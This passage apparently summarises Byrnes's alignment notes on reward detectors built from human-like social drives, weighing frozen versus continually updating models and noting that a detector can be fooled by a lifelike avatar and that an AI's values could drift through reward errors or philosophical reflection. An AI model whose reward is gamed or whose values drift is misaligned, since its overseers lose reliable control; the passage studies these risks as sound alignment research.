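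Byrnes describes this dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* and finds both options hard to accept. The dilemma also affects the other designs. A gate that lets a detector learn only from real people will open for a sufficiently lifelike avatar. In an assistance game, a fixed model of the client becomes wrong if a stroke weakens her smile. A model that keeps learning needs other evidence of what she feels, and that evidence may also contain errors.

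If he has to choose, Byrnes mostly prefers to let the updates continue, because people's desires also keep changing throughout their lives. He hopes an AI with good values would use foresight to protect the ones it considers important. For this to work, the AI must acquire good values before the errors in its reward can do much damage. He would also have an early AI study and discuss dangerous technologies before anyone uses them, which would delay some of the changes that separate things its concepts group together. But he warns that an AI could transform its concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.
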